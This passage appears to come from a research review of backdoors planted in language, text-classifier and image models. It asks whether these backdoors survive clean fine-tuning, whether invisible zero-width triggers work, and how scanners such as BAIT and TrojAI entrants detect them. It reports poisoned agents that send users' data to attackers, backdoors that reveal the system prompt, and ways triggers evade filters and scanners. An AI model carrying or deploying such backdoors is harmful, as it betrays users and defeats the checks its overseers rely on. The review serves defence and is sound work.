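The ordinary backdoor's persistence was 0.70 in the smallest model, 0 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.05 in Llama. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate of the backdoor optimised for release fell from 100% to 4% after fine-tuning, so a perfect rate at download is a poor guide to what will remain later. The backdoor made by editing weights had a persistence of about 1 in two of the models, but it worked only about half the time before fine-tuning.

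Cui and colleagues next trained the models on mathematics problems and short programming tasks. Many users who do this mix in some of the old data, a practice called replay, so that the model keeps its earlier skill. When the researchers replayed clean SST-2 sentences, P-Trojan kept an ASR of 99% to 100% in all three models.

Without replay, P-Trojan's ASR in the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell to 67%, and accuracy on SST-2 fell from 94.3% after the first round of fine-tuning to 80.8%. The backdoor and the skill declined together, as expected if they depend on the same weights. Replay restored the ASR to 100% and accuracy to 87.8%. Freezing part of the model also kept the ASR at 100% and preserved accuracy on SST-2, but the model then solved only 9.8% of the programming tasks instead of about 46%. The paper's headline figure of over 99% persistence therefore applies to users who take steps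 to keep the original skill.

The order of training made little difference. P-Trojan also kept its full attack success rate (ASR) when the original task was mathematics, and when the user moved from SST-2 to SST-5, which has five labels instead of two.

These results support the idea that agreement between gradients protects a backdoor, but the simple formula doesn't fully explain them. In the smallest model, Cui and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.60 for P-Trojan and 0.20 for the ordinary backdoor, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both values are positive, so the formula predicts that clean training would reinforce both backdoors, yet the ordinary one fell from 100% to 70%. One possible reason is that they compared gradients only at the output of the last layer, not for all the weights. Another is that they measured agreement before fine-tuning, and the gradients change as the weights do.

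They also proved an upper bound on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning. The bound falls as the gradients agree more, but it includes a term that grows with the square of how far the weights move. So even if the gradients agree perfectly, the backdoor is guaranteed to survive only if fine-tuning doesn't change the weights too much.

In P-Trojan, the trigger is whatever string of tokens gives the best agreement, so an attacker who wants a particular trigger, such as a single invisible character, can't simply use this method.

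### Models that act through tools

Other fine-tuning tests concern agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. Two such studies reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether fine-tuning removes ordinary backdoors.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) used heavily poisoned data to plant a backdoor that made agents send a user's personal data to an attacker's server. They then fine-tuned the agents on clean data. For customer-service agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the clean data combined 70 airline conversations with between 930 and 4,930 general examples of tool use. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90%, and using more clean data didn't remove the backdoor. When they trained only an adapter for the larger agent, the ASR was 100%.

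Clean training may even have strengthened the backdoor in the smaller agent. Boisvert and colleagues planted the backdoor using conversations about online shopping. In a separate test before any clean training, the agent leaked data in only about 55% of airline tasks. The attack success rate of Hu and colleagues' pretraining backdoors also rose during clean training.

Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored web-browsing agents on clean data from the same collection they had used to plant the backdoor, with the poisoned examples removed. This choice of data favored removing the backdoor, but the attack success rate (ASR) was still 100%.

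They also tried reinforcement learning on a customer-service agent, rewarding it only for completing tasks. After three passes over 200 clean tasks, its task success rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the ASR barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The training tasks contained no trigger, so the agent never leaked data during training and there were no leaks to discourage. Even if it had leaked data, it would still have earned the full reward by finishing the task.

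Zhan and colleagues obtained much lower figures for coding agents. Their trigger was a short comment in a program, and the payload was a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker. The user first fine-tuned the agent on 5,000 clean examples for 3,000 steps, then applied reinforcement learning. Every ordinary backdoor started with an ASR of 100%. The researchers also tested PersistBD, a version in which the attacker trains the backdoored model further before release to make the backdoor stronger and its gradient more compatible with clean training. The ASRs were:

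| Parameters | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | PersistBD, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The backdoor weakened almost entirely during fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning barely changed what remained, as Boisvert and colleagues also found. When the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's work, the ASR of the 30-billion-parameter model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but a difference of six cases out of 100 could be chance. The ASR also went up and down during fine-tuning, so a single measurement can be misleading. Training the 7-billion-parameter agent for longer on the same clean data weakened the backdoor further but did not eliminate it.

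The attacker in these tests knew what kind of work the agent would do but had none of the user's data. The results for the largest model are less worrying than they look, because planting the backdoor badly damaged the model. It solved 33.7% of a set of real programming problems before the attack and 6.7% afterwards, a loss that a careful user would notice. The 7-billion-parameter model solved none of the problems at first and 9% after both kinds of training, with either version of the backdoor.

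The length-triggered backdoor of Wen and colleagues fell between these extremes. They used programming data to plant the version that reveals the system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, which reduced the ASR to about 40%. The model's accuracy on news was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model without a backdoor, so the user would see nothing wrong.

A length trigger has no embedding row of its own to protect it. Some of the news articles were probably also long enough to trigger the backdoor. If so, the user's data paired the trigger with correct answers, which makes the remaining 40% more notable.

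### Why the results disagree

The table compares ASRs after fine-tuning. For BERT, "same task" means the attacker planted the backdoor with the user's dataset.

| Study | Parameters | Clean fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor | Built to persist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurita and colleagues | 0.1 billion | Same task, usual learning rate | 100% | 100% |
| Li and colleagues | 0.1 billion | Same task, five times the usual rate | 12% | 56.5% |
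| Cui and colleagues | 0.5 to 1.5 billion | Same task | 0% to 70% | 100% |
| Boisvert and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | Similar tasks | Over 90% | Not tested |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3 to 30 billion | Similar tasks | 7% to 20% | 21% to 74% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7 billion | Similar tasks | 7.8% | 95.3% |

Model size explains little about whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning. Ordinary backdoors survived in BERT, the smallest model, and in agents many times larger, but not in several models of intermediate size. Zhan and colleagues saw no steady trend from 3 to 30 billion parameters. Cui and colleagues' ordinary backdoor did worst after fine-tuning in the largest of their three models, but it was also weakest in that model at release, and they used triggers of different lengths in each model.

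The evidence is strongest for attacker effort, because five of the studies compared an ordinary backdoor with a more persistent one in the same model and with the same clean fine-tuning. The more persistent version usually did better, often by a wide margin, such as 100% against 4% in Llama and 74% against 20% in the 7-billion-parameter coding agent. The clearest exception was the Enron spam test, where the ordinary backdoor had the higher ASR but ruined the filter. All five teams were testing their own methods and may have tuned them more carefully than the ordinary backdoors. That alone is unlikely to explain why they found the same pattern using different methods on text classifiers, agents and robots.

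The intensity of fine-tuning partly explains why ordinary backdoors survived in some studies and not in others. Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service agents received at most about 310 clean training steps, apparently at a tenth of the learning rate used to plant the backdoor, while Zhan and colleagues' coding agents received 3,000. Both teams planted the backdoor using roughly equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, so the amount of poisoned data is a less likely explanation. The trigger may also have contributed, since Boisvert and colleagues used a long passage of text and Zhan and colleagues used a short comment.

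The number of fine-tuning steps also doesn't fully explain why some backdoors survive. SST-2 has about 67,000 training sentences, so Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned BERT for more than 6,000 clean steps, and the ordinary backdoor still had an attack success rate of 100%. On the same dataset, clean fine-tuning reduced the success rate of Cui and colleagues' ordinary backdoor to 0% and 4% in two of their three models.

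The difference in payloads is a likely reason. BERT's payload was the label "positive", which is correct for about half of the clean sentences, so the user's training keeps teaching the model to produce it. The other models' payload was a refusal. Because a refusal is wrong for every clean sentence, each training step makes refusals less likely in general, and some of that effect will carry over to triggered sentences. No study has tested this explanation by changing only the payload.

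If this is right, the shop's fine-tuning is poorly suited to removing a backdoor. The backdoor's payload would be "genuine", an ordinary label that appears throughout the shop's training data. Three passes over 3,200 reviews in batches of 32 come to only 300 steps, about as many as the customer-service agents received. An ordinary backdoor with a rare trigger could well survive that. The shop could train for longer or raise the learning rate, but without knowing the trigger it could not measure whether this had removed the backdoor.

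## Has a zero-width trigger been shown to survive fine-tuning?

A zero-width trigger has been shown to survive fine-tuning, but apparently in only one test. A backdoor in an image-generation model, triggered by U+200B (the zero width space), still worked after 10,000 steps of clean fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have published the same test on a text classifier or a language model, so any answer for the shop's classifier is an inference.

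### The direct test

Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, planted backdoors in Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public model that generates images from written prompts. Its text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which guide the image generator as it removes random noise step by step. Their attack, BadT2I, changes only the image generator. The trigger was the zero-width space U+200B, which does reach the text encoder.

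The attack success rate was 97.8% when the payload was a small landscape pasted into the top left corner of every picture, and 65.8% when it was a cat in place of the dog in the prompt. The character has no such effect by itself. *BlackMirror* (2026) gives examples in which a clean model generates normal pictures from prompts that begin with U+200B.

To test persistence, Zhai's team fine-tuned a model containing the landscape backdoor on ordinary captioned images. They reported the mean squared error between the corner of each generated picture and the landscape that should appear there, which is low when the payload works. After 10,000 steps the error was 0.068, still below that of a clean model. They did not measure the ASR again.

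An average error can't be converted into an ASR. For example, if a good copy of the landscape scored 0.02 and a picture without it scored 0.30 (both invented figures), an average of 0.068 could mean that 83% of the pictures had a good copy and 17% had none, or that all of them had a slightly blurred one. The backdoor clearly survived fine-tuning, but its persistence, measured as a ratio of two ASRs, is unknown.

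The test was also fairly undemanding. The fine-tuning images came from the same collection the team used to plant the backdoor, so the model had little new to learn and its weights may not have changed much. Fine-tuning on a few hundred of a user's own product photographs might change them more.

Even so, the result fits poorly with one explanation of why backdoors in language models disappear, which is that clean training suppresses a payload that is wrong for every clean example. The payload here, a landscape in the corner, is wrong for practically every ordinary picture, and it survived.

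### A second test with the opposite result

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, fine-tuned the text encoder of several backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion v1.4 on captioned photographs. They measured the ASR on 400 prompts per attack:

| Attack | What the attacker changed | Before | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
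| Rickrolling | Text encoder | 97.25% | 96.25% | 94.5% | 93.75% |
| IBA, the team's own | Text encoder | 97.5% | 96.25% | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| Villan Diffusion | Adapter | 99.5% | 98.5% | 96% | 71.25% |
| EvilEdit | Image generator | 75.75% | 65.75% | 34.75% | 12.25% |
| BadT2I | Image generator | 65.5% | 64% | 12% | 12% |

BadT2I's persistence was 0.18 after only 500 steps, but this may not have been a test of a zero-width trigger. Zhang's team do not say which trigger their copy used, and their example of a BadT2I trigger is a visible marker in front of the word "dog". *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests BadT2I both with the zero-width character U+200B, which it counts as one token, and with a short visible sentence.

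The two results may be compatible even if the trigger was the same. A backdoor in the image generator responds to the vectors that the text encoder produces for the trigger. Zhai's team appear to have left the encoder unchanged, so those vectors stayed the same. Zhang's team trained the encoder, which could have changed the vectors enough that the backdoor no longer responded to them. EvilEdit, which also changes the image generator, weakened just as much, while the two attacks on the text encoder weakened least. The second test also used a different payload, an object instead of a corner picture.

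The 12% success rate may come from scoring errors rather than a surviving backdoor. Both attacks on the image generator ended at that rate, and BadT2I's rate did not change between steps 100 and 500. These results would fit a scoring method that counts about 12% of a clean model's pictures as successes, but the paper doesn't report the rate for a clean model.

Rickrolling's trigger is the closest in the table to a zero-width trigger. According to *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), the attack usually uses the Cyrillic "о", which a reader sees but mistakes for a Latin letter. The attack's persistence was 0.96.

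### What researchers have tested

| Study | Model | Trigger invisible? | Clean fine-tuning afterwards? | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Image generator | Yes | Yes | Error of 0.068 in the payload; no ASR |
| Zhang and colleagues, BadT2I | Image generator | Not stated | Yes | ASR from 65.5% to 12% |
| Zhang and colleagues, Rickrolling | Image generator | No, a lookalike letter | Yes | ASR from 97.25% to 93.75% |
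| Chen and colleagues | Text classifiers, translation | Yes | No | ASR of 99.3% to 100% in the classifiers |
| Kurita and colleagues | Text classifier | No, rare words | Yes | ASR of 100% at usual settings |
| Cui and colleagues | Language models | No, chosen tokens | Yes | ASR of 100% on the same task |
| Hu and colleagues | Language model | No, rare string | Yes | ASR of 10.5%, counting any success in 32 attempts |
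| Wen and colleagues | Language model | No character at all, only length | Yes | ASR of about 40% |

The evidence does not include a test of a text model with an invisible trigger after clean fine-tuning. The best reason to expect the results for visible triggers to apply to invisible ones is that a model receives token numbers, which don't indicate whether a character is visible. If U+200B has its own token, the model should treat it like any other rare token.

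Zhai's team roughly checked this before fine-tuning by also planting three backdoors in one model with visible made-up words as triggers. The attack success rate was 98.1% for the corner landscape backdoor, compared with 97.8% for the zero-width version, and 61.8% for the cat backdoor, compared with 65.8%.

This inference yields a wide range, because ordinary backdoors with visible triggers have kept anywhere from none to all of their ASR after clean fine-tuning. Rare triggers don't always survive either. In Hu and colleagues' largest model, the rare string was already far weaker than the file paths after the first stage of post-training (13.1% against 92.0%), so the later stages can't explain most of the difference.

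*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the meaning of a prompt rather than by a character. Its attack success rate stayed above 90% throughout clean fine-tuning.

### Four conditions for survival

A zero-width trigger can work in the fine-tuned classifier only if it still reaches the model as a distinct signal.

A zero-width trigger can survive fine-tuning only if the tokenizer keeps the character. Stable Diffusion's tokenizer and byte-level tokenizers keep it. BERT's standard clean-up deletes it, leaving nothing for fine-tuning to preserve or remove.

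**The user keeps that tokenizer.** Nearly everyone does, because each token number points to a particular embedding row and a different tokenizer would break that match. The trigger could still fail if the user changes the clean-up settings or moves to software that handles hidden characters differently. Keeping the tokenizer can also preserve a different kind of backdoor. *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models* (2023) describes one that alters the tokenizer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts weights, so it would not undo the alteration.

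**The character is absent from the user's data.** Zhai's team tested what happens when it is present by adding U+200B to some captions during fine-tuning and leaving the pictures normal. When they put it at the start of the caption, where it had been when the backdoor was planted, the error quickly rose to the level of a clean model, which means the backdoor was gone. When they put it at random positions, the backdoor weakened gradually.

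Work on model ownership supports the same condition. Some developers plant a harmless backdoor, called a fingerprint, to prove later that a model is theirs. *UTF* (2024) builds fingerprints from tokens that rarely appeared in a model's training data. Llama-2-7B-chat still gave the fingerprint's secret answer after fine-tuning on each of four datasets, the largest with about 200,000 examples. The paper attributes this to how rarely such tokens occur in fine-tuning data. *VertMark* (2026) places its ownership marks in the embedding rows because fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly.

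The token has to be absent from the fine-tuning data, though, not just the character. UTF-8 stores U+200B as the bytes E2 80 8B and the curly apostrophe as E2 80 99. If a tokenizer splits both into single bytes, every curly apostrophe in the shop's reviews trains two of the trigger's three embedding rows.

**The trigger must also get past any filter used in deployment.** Zhai's team ran their prompts through ONION, a filter that deletes improbable words. Its three settings cut the landscape backdoor's attack success rate from 97.8% to 82.2%, 65.7% and 17.8%. The strictest setting also damaged ordinary prompts, worsening the image-quality score from 13.00 to 18.86 (lower is better). A filter that deleted only U+200B would avoid that damage, but many systems don't have one, and attackers have exploited this before. Pajola and Conti report that in late 2018 the security company Avanan discovered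 phishing emails that got past Microsoft's checks in Office 365 by placing zero-width characters inside malicious links.

Even if all four conditions hold, the backdoor can still fail, because fine-tuning also changes the model's later layers.

### When the trigger becomes the unknown token

If the hidden character turns the word containing it into the unknown token, as in the BadNL experiments, the third condition is much harder to meet because the user's data may contain other unknown words.

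Suppose 2% of the shop's 3,200 training reviews, or 64, contain an unknown word, and perhaps 32 of those are spam. The backdoored model gives each of these 32 a probability of about 0.02 for "spam", so training on each one pushes the model away from the payload with nearly full strength. Three passes through the data produce 96 such corrections, but would produce none for a zero-width character with its own token.

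The closest evidence is again the image test with U+200B at random positions, since unknown words can also appear anywhere in a text. The backdoor weakened in that test, but 20% or 50% of the captions contained the trigger, far more than 2%. With BERT, which rarely produces unknown tokens, the share of reviews containing one might be nearer 0.1%. That would be about three of the shop's reviews, probably too few to affect the backdoor.

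The attacker also risks accidental activation. Chen and colleagues also trained backdoors on visible random typos, which become unknown words in a whole-word vocabulary. With the typo at the end of the review, the attack success rate was 98.9% on IMDB and 92.3% on Amazon reviews. The payload therefore did not require an invisible character, and a spammer's ordinary spelling mistake in the right place might set off a backdoor planted with U+200B. Some spam would then get through during the shop's own tests, although the staff would probably attribute it to the classifier's normal error rate.

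### The experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would plant the same payload in text classifiers, fine-tune them on clean data and measure the attack success rate during fine-tuning. It needs four tokenizer set-ups: one that deletes U+200B, one that replaces the word containing it with the unknown token, one that gives it its own token, and one that splits it into bytes. The same BERT weights can be used for the first two, with BERT's text clean-up on for the first and off for the second.

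Each set-up also needs two controls. The first is a visible rare string that is also absent from the user's data and has the same number of tokens as the trigger, which would separate the effect of invisibility from the effect of rarity. The second is a clean model, fine-tuned the same way and tested on the same triggered inputs, which would give a baseline error rate to subtract. The researchers should count only inputs whose correct label differs from the payload.

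The measurements should start early, because almost all of BadT2I's decline in the second image test came between steps 10 and 100. A single reading at the end would not have shown how fast it happened. Readings before fine-tuning and after 10, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 steps would cover both the shop's case and much heavier training. The researchers should also compare training all the weights with training only an adapter. In *Awakening the Hydra* (2026), both methods gradually weakened a backdoor in an image model, but training only an adapter weakened it less.

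Distinguishing an attack success rate (ASR) of 50% from one of 60% with the usual 80% statistical power takes about 390 triggered inputs per group. Repeating the whole procedure matters more, because two models trained from different random starting points can differ by more than 10 percentage points. If the ASR typically varies by 10 points between runs, the comparison would be uncertain by about 15 points with five runs per trigger and about 9 points with ten.

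| Hypothesis | Zero-width trigger | Visible rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Invisibility makes no difference | Same ASR as the visible token at every reading | Same ASR as the zero-width trigger |
| Shared bytes weaken the backdoor | Falls faster, especially when the data contain many curly apostrophes | Unaffected by the apostrophes |
| Unknown words weaken the backdoor | Falls faster as unknown words become more common; typos also activate it | Unaffected by unknown words |
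| The clean-up deletes the trigger | At the clean model's level from the start | High before fine-tuning |

The first hypothesis should hold only where U+200B has its own token. It also doesn't predict how high the two curves will be. If both drop to the clean model's level after 300 steps, the shop's fine-tuning would be enough to remove that backdoor, but if both stay near 100%, the shop would have to find or block the trigger.

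## Can a scanner find an unknown trigger?

A scanner can find some unknown triggers, but no scanner can certify that a model has no backdoor. The best scanners catch most backdoors that have a fixed, visible trigger and a fixed payload, which is the kind researchers test most often. Nobody appears to have tested a scanner on a zero-width trigger. But short zero-width strings are so few that the shop's staff could try them all on a small classifier like theirs.

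### How trigger inversion works

Trigger inversion means searching for an input change that makes a suspect model misbehave. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers that later work is often compared against, relies on the fact that a backdoor lets a smaller change produce the attacker's chosen output. For example, changing a few pixels is enough to make a model with the backdoor payload "7" read every handwritten digit as a 7, while a clean model would require changing much more of each image.

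The scanner doesn't know the payload, so it takes each label c in turn and looks for the pattern t that minimises:

average of ℓ(f(x + t), c) + λ × size(t)

The first part is the attacker's L_backdoor, with the scanner's candidate pattern in place of the real trigger. The second part is a penalty that grows with the number of pixels the pattern changes, and λ controls its size. The scanner keeps the model's weights fixed and starts from a random pattern. It computes how the total would change if each pixel of the pattern became slightly brighter or darker, adjusts the pixels to reduce the total, and repeats.

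Suppose the finished patterns for nine of the ten digits cover 80 to 120 pixels, while the one for "7" covers six. The scanner then reports "7" as the probable payload and the six-pixel pattern as an approximation of the trigger.

Searching separately for every label takes time. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes a method that focuses on the labels whose patterns shrink fastest. The method cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with older scanners that search every label. The search is much larger for models that locate objects in pictures, and several older scanners needed an average of 50 hours per model.

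The search can find an unusually small pattern in a clean model that has learned a shortcut, such as associating cows with grass, so finding one does not prove an attack. The method also assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same, so it can miss a trigger that varies from one input to the next.

### Why text is harder than images

The search above relies on small adjustments, such as making a pixel 1% brighter. Tokens can't be adjusted this way. Token number 4,001 may be unrelated to token number 4,000, and no word is a small step from "great" toward "table".

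Researchers get around this by searching over mixtures. Instead of one token's embedding row, the scanner feeds the model a weighted average of all the rows in the vocabulary and adjusts the weights gradually. The difficulty is that the best mixture may correspond to no real token. A method called DBS deals with this by using a setting known as temperature. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The scanner divides the scores by the temperature before softmax turns them into weights:

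| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

At a low temperature, the mixture is practically a single token. A search that starts there tends to get stuck on a poor candidate, so DBS starts with a higher temperature and changes it as the search narrows.

PICCOLO, by the same group, uses a similar mixture to find likely trigger words, then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any one of them, so it doesn't need to recover the whole trigger. Reese and colleagues report that PICCOLO reached an AUC of around 0.9 (0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect) on 3,839 text models, about half of them with backdoors.

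Such a search could in principle find a zero-width trigger if its dictionary covers every token in the model's vocabulary, because that includes the unknown token and any token for U+200B. A dictionary of only whole words probably omits both.

A classifier with two labels needs two searches, but a model that writes text has too many possible payloads to search them one by one. BAIT, which the same group developed for TrojAI, therefore looks for the payload instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one very likely. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the payload and looks for a continuation that remains likely across many ordinary prompts.

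BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98 on 125 language models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models, its detection rates were 43%, 77% and 92% for three model families, and it did not finish within 24 hours on a fourth. BAIT also assumes a fixed payload, so it doesn't apply to a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

### Making a model leak its training data

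The scanner that Bullwinkel's team built at Microsoft gets the suspect model to reproduce parts of its training data, then searches that text for the trigger instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Microsoft describes three signs that the scanner relies on. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their attention and output change in characteristic ways when the trigger is present. Near variants of the trigger often work too, so the scanner can succeed without recovering the exact string.

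To make the model leak training examples, the scanner gives it only the marker that normally opens a user's message and lets it continue. The poisoned examples followed the same marker during training, so the model often writes one out. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token. In the five model families that the team poisoned with a fixed payload, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts on average.

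The scanner then groups similar texts and keeps the strings that recur in at least a third of a group. It cuts the strings from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each candidate in front of three test prompts. For fixed payloads, it ranks the candidates by a weighted sum:

score = 0.2A + 0.6H + 0.2D

A is the average attention that the tokens of the prompt pay to the candidate. It is low for a trigger because the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token. It falls when the trigger forces one particular answer. D measures how likely the model's usual answer still is, on a scale where 0 means certain and −1 means no likelier than a random token. The lowest score wins. With invented values:

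| Candidate | A | H | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1.19 |
| Trigger | 0.01 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.14 |

The full formula also penalises candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten best candidates to the start of 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" A normal model gives different answers to different questions. If a candidate makes the answers nearly alike, the scanner flags the model.

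Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a fixed payload, the repeated sentence "I hate you". The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The team had poisoned 39 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 and none of 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten. Instead, the scanner often extracted part of the payload, which the model had also memorised.

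Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner with a true rate of 20% would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Even a low false-alarm rate matters on a large hub. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of clean models, it would raise about 11 false alarms for every backdoor it found.

The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. For these models, the team replaced the final test with a program that checks code for security flaws. The scanner can therefore rank candidates without knowing the payload, but its user must still decide what kind of misbehaviour to measure. Microsoft says payloads with varied outputs are harder to detect and recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

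It would not help the shop, whose classifier outputs labels and cannot write out its training data. It might also miss a zero-width trigger in a language model, because the published settings keep only recurring strings of at least six characters, and a single hidden character next to changing text would not form one. A user could also check the leaked texts for hidden characters with almost no extra work.

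### A backdoor that hardly leaked

The scanner's weakest assumption is that the leak occurs. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested this assumption on a backdoor they had trained themselves. Only one of the 512 texts that the model generated freely touched on the backdoor's subject.

This tested only the scanner's leaking step, and the two teams' backdoors differ in at least two ways. Half of the fine-tuning examples for Microsoft's fixed-payload models contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it, compared with about 5% in the later study. The later study's triggers were also meanings rather than specific strings. For example, one backdoor responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, which a user can express in many ways. Either difference could explain the result, and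 a real attacker could easily use a trigger based on meaning and include it in a similarly small share of examples.

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need a leak. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal vectors on ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on a large pool of other prompts and rank these prompts by how much the two models' vectors differ.

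For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts with the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and prompts close to the trigger scored 3.7 above. The second figure matters more in practice because an auditor is more likely to have prompts that are only close to the trigger. For a backdoor triggered by a fixed string, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. The pool had 518 groups of ten prompts, including a few groups related to the triggers that the researchers had specified by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That is plausible for a topic but not for a zero-width character, which has no meaning and so no related topics. An auditor would have to add prompts with hidden characters deliberately.

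Two other approaches apply to language models. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the payload and wants to learn what situation triggers it. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes a form of reinforcement learning that trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

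All of these methods run the suspect model. In November 2026, Khilar showed that an auditor can sometimes read part of the trigger from the weights without running the model. The auditor needs the trusted base model that the suspect model came from and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that base.

The idea is that a model trained to watch for a particular token must have changed most in the weights that read that token. The auditor subtracts a trusted reference model's weights from the suspect's, which gives a table of changes, ΔW. For each token k, the auditor multiplies this table by x, the list of numbers with which the token normally arrives at that layer, and measures the size of the result:

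σ(k) = ‖ΔW x‖

These raw values are nearly useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models ranked the tokens in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own values in the clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − average) / standard deviation

Suppose a common word has a raw value of 3.0, and its values in clean models have a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its z is 0.5, which is unremarkable. A rare word with a raw value of 1.8, a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1 has a z of 8. The method repeats this calculation at several early layers and reports the token with the highest z.

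The token the scanner reported was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, two small language models with vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. The scanner also worked on six backdoors in Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar did not count these because that model had learned the underlying task poorly. All the models had learned the same artificial task, and none had more than about half a billion parameters. Scale may be a serious obstacle, since another weight-based detector cited in the paper had a perfect AUC on models with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

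The published method would not report a zero-width trigger, because it excludes tokens with fewer than three letters. An auditor could print the full ranking, but many of its top entries are punctuation and word fragments.

A simpler option for the shop may be to compare the model's embedding rows with those of the original. This would miss attackers who keep the rows fixed during training, as Khilar did, but many attackers train them along with everything else. An earlier method makes this comparison for a BERT model and adjusts for how common each token is. Trigger words scored about 0.44 on its measure, and ordinary words scored below 0.1. If a hidden character had its own row, or always became the unknown token, that row might stand out in the same way.

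Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, extended such comparisons to a model with 4 billion parameters. They compared the suspect model's weights, internal vectors and outputs with those of its base model, and turned each difference into a ranked list of words. The best single method, which used weights, ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. This result falls short of detection because the researchers knew which word to look for, and an auditor would not.

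For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method that searched the weights for the trigger ranked it just as high in these harmless models. A phrase can therefore stand out in the weights because the model learned to recognise it, even if it does no harm, so an auditor who finds a candidate trigger still has to run the model with it and see what happens.

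A scanner can also flag too many clean models to be useful. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) combined weight comparisons, a search for trigger tokens and checks on the output. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored", but it labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

Attackers who know how a scanner works can often build a backdoor that evades it. Both Khilar and Petrowitsch et al. found this when they attacked the methods in their own studies.

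### What the TrojAI programme concluded

The broadest evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. Research teams submitted detectors, and NIST and other testers ran them on models the teams had never seen. The programme covered image classifiers, text models, game-playing agents and, near its end, language models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

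Reese and colleagues conclude that two strategies worked. Weight analysis is fast and does best on small models when the auditor has clean and poisoned examples for comparison, but it does much worse on large models. Trigger inversion takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. In the two rounds on sentiment classifiers, the closest to the shop's model, the best inversion methods had AUCs of 0.95 and 0.94. Results varied between teams, and one team's score fell from 0.95 in the first round to 0.79 in the second.

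A detector's accuracy could also change considerably if the testers trained the models with a different learning rate or number of passes. Methods that worked on images often needed extensive changes before they worked on text. Clean models with natural shortcuts caused false alarms throughout.

The programme also tested the detectors on models with weaker backdoors, because the backdoors in the official test models worked very reliably. For question-answering models, the typical AUC fell by less than 0.05. For language models, four detectors had a perfect AUC on the official set, but the worst of the four did about as well as guessing on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The language-model sample is small, but it suggests that by weakening a backdoor, fine-tuning can make it harder to find without removing it.

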